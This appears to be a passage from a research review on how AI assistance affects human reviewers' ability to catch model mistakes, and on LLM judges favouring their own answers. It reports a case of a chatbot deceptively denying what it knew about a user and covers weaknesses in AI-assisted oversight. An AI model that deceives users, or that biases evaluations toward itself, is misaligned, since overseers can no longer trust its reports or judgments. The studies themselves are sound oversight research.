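The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But the majority vote beat the model, 71.3% to 60.5%, on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

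They then gave separate groups different parts of the model's output. The table covers seven of the nine displays and compares each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with an unassisted group's.

| Display | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
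| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

People over-relied on the model when its verdict came with an explanation or a confidence level. When they saw the evidence, an explanation and the verdict together, they were right on 86% of the sentences the model got right, but they made more mistakes on the sentences it got wrong, which cancelled out most of the gain. People may have ignored the opposing arguments, which took twice as much reading as any other display.

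Only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Where the model was right, people with this help were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. Where it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%. The two unassisted figures imply an average of about 67%, not 69.3%, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain. The quotes could still be useful even when the model reached the wrong verdict.

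In a further round, the majority vote of people who saw this evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% with routing to people who had no assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with confidence made people less accurate overall.

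### When the assistant is usually right

A verdict with an explanation can still help if the assistant makes few mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which a court can rule for the creditor because the defendant never responded. They randomly assigned 66 law students to check the case files with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant gave a verdict and an explanation that cited passages in the files.

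Assisted students were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for unassisted students, and took 26% less time per requirement. Much of the accuracy gain came from assisted students wrongly rejecting fewer valid files. When the assistant was wrong, assisted students still judged most items correctly, though slightly fewer than unassisted students did.

The assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while Jain and colleagues' model was right on only 60.5% of the sentences they sent to people. There were therefore fewer cases in which over-reliance could do harm. The citations may also have helped, since a student can quickly check a quoted payment date against the file. But no group saw the verdicts without citations, so the trial doesn't show how much the citations helped.

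### Fewer corrections on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026; not the Shi group that studied position bias) is the largest study of the problem, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

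Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, so people had plenty of room to improve on the model.

The researchers tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

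| Committee accuracy | Possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, unassisted | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong, unassisted | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

In the Gemini results, as in the invented example, overall accuracy was higher but the committees corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. With Sonnet's help, the lost corrections outweighed the gains. Even always choosing whichever was right, Sonnet or the assisted committee, would give only about 72% accuracy, down from 78.0%.

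These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the fall. The two methods also used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

"The model got wrong" refers to the model's answer in a separate test, not to the advice people saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web in that test but not while assisting people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's help than without it. Poor advice may explain much of that drop. But search can't explain the results on unsafe robot plans, where people's accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's and 84.9% with Gemini's.

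Offering several answers did little to prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deception and 16% on a task about which of two replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have found the same answer plausible on their own.

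In one deception case, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", an answer that assumed the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people correctly called the denial deceptive. Sonnet's list included an argument that the denial was truthful, and two of the three assisted people called the denial honest.

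Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

### When to use the person's answer

Dividing items between people and a model helps only if there is some way to tell which is more likely to be right on each item. Jain and colleagues' model was much less accurate on sentences where it had low confidence, and people did better than the model on those sentences.

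That didn't carry over to more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with crowdworkers on tasks involving knowledge, reasoning, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Routing items between people and the model by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

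Shi and colleagues had more human corrections but still couldn't identify them reliably. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and human and model answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A second model wouldn't easily replace the person, because Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's.

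A model's help doesn't always make people less likely to correct its mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the second gain wasn't statistically significant. People got few of these items right on their own, so there were few correct judgments that the model's help could lead them to change.

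### Developers with a model's code review

Over-reliance can also make people miss flaws that the model doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that illustrates this, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024). Twenty-nine experienced developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. They worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers it was automated.

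GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. The developers who used the reviews evidently added little to what GPT-4 had found. If they had also caught half of the problems it missed, they would have reported about 71%.

Developers with GPT-4's reviews reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 without help. But the extra problems were mostly minor, and GPT-4 didn't help developers find more of the severe ones. "Severe" is relative here, because independent developers rated the planted problems 2.2 out of 3 for severity on average, and most affected how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked.

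The automated reviews also drew developers' attention to the same places. Across all their reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, while those with GPT-4's help commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have written their own. Neither kind of help saved time, but with only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

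GPT-4 is a weak reviewer by current standards, and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested are much better at finding bugs. Help from a current model might therefore increase the number of severe problems people report, even if people still add little to what the model finds.

### Testing stronger assistants

Among these studies, the complete review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment comes closest to varying the assistant's strength. Developers who received it usually reported all the planted problems, so people do pass on correct criticism. But because the researchers wrote that review and it contained no mistakes, this condition can't show whether people would catch the rarer errors of a strong but imperfect model.

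In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did vary the model, but they had people answer questions instead of judging answers. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The models' accuracy on their own differed by 25 percentage points. The gap was only 9 points when people used the models straight away, and 5 when people first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out details that the models needed. Llama made more reasoning mistakes than GPT-4o, but people caught some of both models' mistakes.

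A similar experiment on judging would randomly assign people to work alone, with a weaker assistant, or with a stronger one. Both assistants should come from the same model family and use the same display, to rule out training method and presentation as explanations for the result. Running one model at two levels of reasoning effort would test a different kind of strength. The researchers would also need reliable correctness labels and a record of the advice each person saw.

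A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder items, which people might judge less accurately even without help. Comparing people's accuracy on each assistant's mistakes therefore wouldn't be enough. The unassisted group's accuracy on the same items provides a baseline, and the two assistants can be compared directly on items that both get wrong.

The number of judgments needed also grows as the assistant improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, detecting a fall in accuracy from 36% to 22% takes about 160 independent judgments of wrong advice per group. That requires about 460 judgments per group in total if the assistant is wrong on 35% of items, but 3,200 if it is wrong on 5%. Including more of the strong assistant's mistakes would reduce the total, but people might then learn to distrust it more than they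 would in normal use. The experiment should also run long enough for people to become practised, since Jain and colleagues' evidence display stopped helping practised participants.

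## When judges prefer their own answers

A model that grades a benchmark often judges its own answers alongside other models'. If a strong model usually picks its own, it may be biased or its answers may be better, so how often it picks them isn't enough to tell which.

### Legitimate and harmful choices

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses correctness labels to separate the two. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and Python programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and gave its verdict without reasoning.

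Two of the study's measures use only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

- **Legitimate self-preference ratio:** of the times the judge picks its own answer, the share in which that answer is right.
- **Harmful self-preference propensity:** of the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the opponent's is right, the share in which the judge still picks its own.

The table gives both measures for the Qwen2.5 judges, along with how often they picked the right answer.

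| Judge size (parameters) | Judging accuracy, MATH500 | Legitimate ratio, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.1% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| 7 billion | 82.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| 14 billion | 73.8% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| 32 billion | 90.6% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| 72 billion | 92.4% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

In mathematics, the largest judge is nearly always right when it picks its own answer. But when its answer is wrong and the opponent's is right, it picks its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models are also more confident in their mistakes.

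The 86% is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate is 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small and 100% against the other five. The weakest opponents can only have beaten a 72-billion-parameter model on a few problems, so the 100% rates against them are based on very little data.

The harmful rate also doesn't rise with size in every family. Among the Llama judges, it is 33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 34% for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500, but it rises from 30% to 73% on MMLU.

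### A higher rate but fewer harmful choices

A strong judge can have a higher harmful rate than a weak one and still make far fewer harmful choices. Suppose two judges each answer 1,000 questions and compare their answers with those of the same opponent. The opponent gets 500 right, and neither judge declares ties.

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answers correctly | 880 | 300 |
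| Judge right, opponent wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Judge picks its own right answer | 390 | 80 |
| Judge wrong, opponent right | 20 | 300 |
| Judge picks its own wrong answer | 16 | 120 |
| Harmful rate | 80% | 40% |
| Legitimate ratio | 96% | 40% |

The strong judge's harmful rate is twice as high, but it makes only 16 harmful choices, compared with 120 for the weak judge. The strong judge is clearly better for ranking models on these questions. Its advantage would shrink on a benchmark of problems chosen to be hard for it, because it would be wrong more often and its harmful rate would apply to more pairs.

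### Does skill at a task make a better judge?

Models that did better on a task also tended to judge answers to it more accurately. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for factual knowledge and 0.899 for programming. These figures are uncertain because there were so few models. The 95% confidence interval for the factual knowledge correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

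Part of the correlation is also built into the test, because one answer in every pair is the judge's own. In the invented example, the strong judge picks the right answer in 394 of 420 pairs, or 94%. If it always picked its own answer without reading either, it would score 95%.

The results against GPT-4o show how much the opponent matters. On MMLU, judging accuracy falls from 74.8% for Qwen2.5 7B to 60.4% for the 72B model, and on MBPP+ it falls from 64.3% to 42.1%. In most pairs where only one answer is correct, the smaller judge's own answer is probably the wrong one, so the judge can score well by choosing GPT-4o's. The larger judge is more evenly matched with GPT-4o and has to work out which answer is right. On MATH500, however, accuracy against GPT-4o rises with size, from 60.6% to 76.4%.

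The link between skill and judging also appears on JudgeBench, which is better evidence because most of its judges didn't write either answer.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning reduces harmful choices. Five of the judges gave verdicts with and without a short written argument, typically 100 to 500 tokens long. For longer reasoning, about 500 to 1,500 tokens, they used models of similar size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table gives the harmful rate averaged over the five judges in each condition.

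| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Reasoning helped least on MMLU, presumably because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact. The first two columns are the cleaner comparison because they use the same models, while the long-reasoning judges were trained differently and judged a different set of answers, their own. The study also didn't test Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the 86% rate, with reasoning.

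### Favouritism or a hard question?

A high harmful rate doesn't prove that a judge favours itself. The questions a strong model gets wrong are unusually hard for it, so it might misjudge any model's answers to them. Suppose a judge answered 17:15 to the earlier train question, and its opponent gave the correct answer, 17:25. If the judge picks 17:15, it may be favouring its own answer, or it may have made the same arithmetic mistake twice.

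*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates these explanations. The researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the opponent's right answer, and ask the judge again. They then calculate:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

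On the MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it gave its own answers an average 54.1% chance of being better, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers. The 20-point difference is its excess preference for its own answers, and the other 34 points are errors it would make no matter which model wrote the answer. The 54.1% is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86% partly because this study averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting its final verdicts.

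Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues'. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that those studies' methods measured. In half of the experiments, the remaining preference wasn't statistically significant.

That average is misleading for strong judges because it includes experiments where the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own, which count as reductions of more than 100%. The table shows the excess in percentage points, which tends to grow with model size.

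| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |

For Qwen2.5-72B, 31% to 40% of the measured self-preference remains, depending on the task. The samples are small, however, and this judge's MATH500 figure comes from only 20 wrong answers.

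The excess could still arise without self-preference if a strong model writes more convincing wrong answers than the models that supply the substitutes. To check this, the researchers used substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess over the three tasks fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 4.4 to 2.1. The margin of error is about seven points, so Qwen's remaining excess is barely distinguishable from zero and Llama's is not distinguishable from zero.

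Another possibility is that the judge believes the wrong answer and would favour any text that reaches it. To test this, the researchers used substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge through different reasoning. The average excess was still 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, so something about the judges' own text also mattered. The judges might recognise their own text, or just find its way of reasoning persuasive.

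The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker on this test. When judges wrote a short argument before the verdict, the excess was lower in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, but on MATH500 it rose for three of the five judges, including Qwen2.5 14B, which went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the benefit is inconsistent. The two sets of results are also hard to compare because they cover very different numbers of items. Reasoning may mostly prevent mistakes unrelated to who wrote the answer.

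### Open-ended tasks

Without correctness labels, researchers need another way to estimate quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the "gold" verdict. On 100 comparisons, the gold verdicts matched human ones 74% of the time. A judge's bias score is the share of wins it gives its own answers minus the share the gold verdicts give those answers.

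Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against Llama 3.1 70B's. It gave them 52.3% of wins, compared with the gold figure of 54.5%, for a bias score of −2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% of wins, so comparing the two judges without the gold figure would wrongly suggest mild favouritism by Qwen.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. *Beyond the Surface* therefore recommends larger judges, which seems to conflict with the growing excess in Roytburg and colleagues' results.

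The two findings are compatible because a judge can get a high bias score just by judging badly. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time. If those answers win only 8% of the time under the gold verdicts, its bias score is 42 points even though it doesn't favour them.

Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the smallest model was roughly guessing. It gave its own losing answers a 49.8% chance of being better and other models' losing answers a 50.0% chance. The 32-billion-parameter model gave its own losing answers a 22.3% chance and other models' losing answers a 10.4% chance. The larger judge therefore made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers.

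Reasoning models had no clear advantage in *Beyond the Surface*. Among three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, the ordinary chat version scored 2.6 points, one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8, and QwQ-32B scored 0.6. But QwQ's score couldn't have exceeded 7.6, because its answers won 92.4% of comparisons by the gold verdicts.

### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges only on answers of about equal quality. (This isn't the Yang group that tested code reviewers.) Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

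Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is the share of pairs written by other models in which it picked a designated answer both times. DeepSeek V3.2 picked its own answer both times in 56.6% of pairs and had a baseline of 34.1%, so its score was about 0.23.

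| Judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 0.124 |
| Qwen3 235B, standard version | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.060 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models'. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot a clearly better one predicted a low bias score. DeepSeek V3.2 was much more biased than the earlier V3-0324. Larger Llama models favoured other models' answers more, although the Llama models come from different releases.

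The measure has two weaknesses. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so some pairs labeled equal may not be. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal label on 79.8% of the cases in a deliberately difficult sample.

Subtracting the baseline mostly corrects for inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues also argue that it removes general preferences for style. Either answer in a pair by other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whichever style wins. A judge that likes brief answers, and writes them, would therefore still get a positive score. Claude's score could be negative for a similar reason, if Claude prefers a style that other models use more.

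### Recent judges

Clear yes-or-no criteria don't remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass individual hidden tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

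These ratios make accurate judges look especially biased. A judge that wrongly passes half of other models' failures can't have a ratio above 2, while one that passes 1% of them can have a ratio as high as 100. The ratio also compares failures on different tests, and GPT-5's bugs may be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on this test.

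Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, and the distortion reached 10 points for some judges.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested more recent models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers measured a judge's bias by subtracting the rank it gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2.

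All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. They can't all be right, because one answer can move up a ranking only if another moves down. The figure slightly overstates how much each judge favours itself, since the other judges push its answer down when they promote their own. If all eight did this equally, it would account for about an eighth of the gap. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

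Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places. The judges evidently favour their own answers even without names attached, but the ranks alone can't show whether they recognise those answers or just judge by the same standards used to write them.

### Reducing the bias

Making answers look more alike reduces self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. But rewriting can also remove real differences in how well the answers are written.

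Training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations had a similar effect. Their bias scores were 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for their developers' own chat versions. This training may make the models more similar to each other without making either a fairer judge of a third model.

Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This lowered bias by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tried. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

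Using a panel of judges from different developers reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own answers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Excluding each judge from votes on its own answers would remove its direct influence, but the remaining judges might still favour related models.

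## Whether self-recognition causes self-preference

One explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. The argument has three premises: models can identify their own text, they favour it because they identify it as theirs, and stronger models identify it better. If all three are true, stronger judges should favour their own answers more, and removing names from the answers wouldn't prevent this.

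Many models can pick out their own text from a pair, and judges favour text labelled as their own. It is much less clear that recognition explains why judges prefer their own answers when there is no label, or that recognition improves as models get stronger.

### The summary experiments

The hypothesis comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human summaries. To measure recognition, they showed a model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. To measure preference, they asked in a separate prompt which summary was better. Each score is the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

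GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human-written ones but not from those of the GPT models. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. The relationship held when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

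Some other trait might have caused the changes in both self-recognition and self-preference, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers also checked whether recognition training had made the models write better summaries, and found a slight preference for the summaries written before training.

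Because the experiment changed recognition deliberately, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between models without this training would be. But the training also changed other things, such as making the models more confident in their choices. A model that gave its own summary a 60% chance on both questions might give it 90% on both after training, even if neither judgement influenced the other. The control tasks don't rule this out, because anything that moves both scores together would preserve the correlation. Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence for a causal link.

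The study also had no labels showing which summary was better. Roytburg and colleagues applied their substitution test to the same task, with untrained models as judges and GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own losing summaries a probability 18 to 23 points lower than other models' losing summaries. By this measure, neither model showed self-preference, so there was none for self-recognition to explain. However, the samples were small (59 to 173 summaries), and the result depends on GPT-5's judgments.

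### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this would look like self-preference. They measured predictability with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token in the text. If it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model.

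One study used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a user's vote. Most of the six open models tended to pick the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more than people did. Among answers with similar perplexity gaps, four of the six models favoured their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, both early chatbots.

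GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of the eight models in the study, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities, so they couldn't test their explanation on it.

GPT-4's score may also overstate its bias. It agreed with users on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42% of those in which they preferred the other answer, which gives a score of 0.52. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs and that users pick the worse answer 10% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with users on 99% of the pairs in which they chose GPT-4's answer and 50% of those in which they chose the other, so it would score 0.49 despite having no bias.

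### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when authorship and predictability come apart.

| Test | If judges favour text they recognise | If judges favour predictable text |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's text is as predictable to the judge as its own | The judge still favours its own | The judge favours neither |
| The judge's own text is reworded so that it is equally predictable but no longer recognisable | The preference disappears | The preference remains |
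| The same text carries a label naming the judge or another model as its author | The label changes the verdict | The label makes no difference |

Both could be partly true, since a model may recognise its text precisely because it finds it predictable.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own text over equally predictable text by others. Wataoka and colleagues found that authorship made little difference for most judges. Pombal and colleagues examined the quarter of outputs most predictable to each of nine open judges. On programming, judges were 1.48 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when they had written the program themselves, but on HealthBench the ratio was only 1.03. The programming ratio was higher for programs that judges recognised as their own (1.88) than for those they didn't recognise. But a judge may claim a program as its own because it has judged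 the program correct, so this doesn't show that recognition came first.

Labels have a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Every element came from the same list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. That advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

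Ten judges scored selections that were labelled, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the true author made no difference. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. In a similar test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

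Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled results also count against the familiarity explanation, because each model's characteristic choices should be familiar to it. This is weak evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' version, which concerns predictable wording, because the wording here was the same for every model.

Training can also change which text a judge identifies as its own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to identify text by Qwen 3 30B as its own. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. Qwen, trained to identify text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B as its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. These shifts fit the recognition hypothesis, but the judges may only have learned to choose a particular style. That would explain why the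 effect was largest when the training questions most resembled the judging task.

A cleaner test would change the judge's belief about authorship without changing the text or retraining the judge. This may be possible. Earlier work described in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) found a pattern in Llama 3 8B's internal activations that researchers could adjust to make the model claim or deny writing any text. Measuring the model's preferences during such adjustments would show whether its belief about authorship affects how it judges unlabelled texts.

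### Rewording the answers

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by making it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Judges compared answers, each with a short explanation, to multiple-choice questions about long passages. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The table shows results for four judges. The last two columns cover cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

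| Judge | Recognition, original | Recognition, reworded | Picked the right answer, original | Picked the right answer, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Rewording the judges' own answers reduced self-preference in every judge, though most of the bias remained. The edits hadn't noticeably made the answers worse, since human raters saw no difference in quality and the judges' assessments changed much less when the same edits were made to other models' answers.

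Even so, recognition doesn't explain the whole pattern well. Mistral rarely identified its own text, yet it picked its own wrong answer 73% of the time and improved the most after rewording. It might still respond to its own style without being able to identify itself as the author. Replacing words also tends to make a text less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

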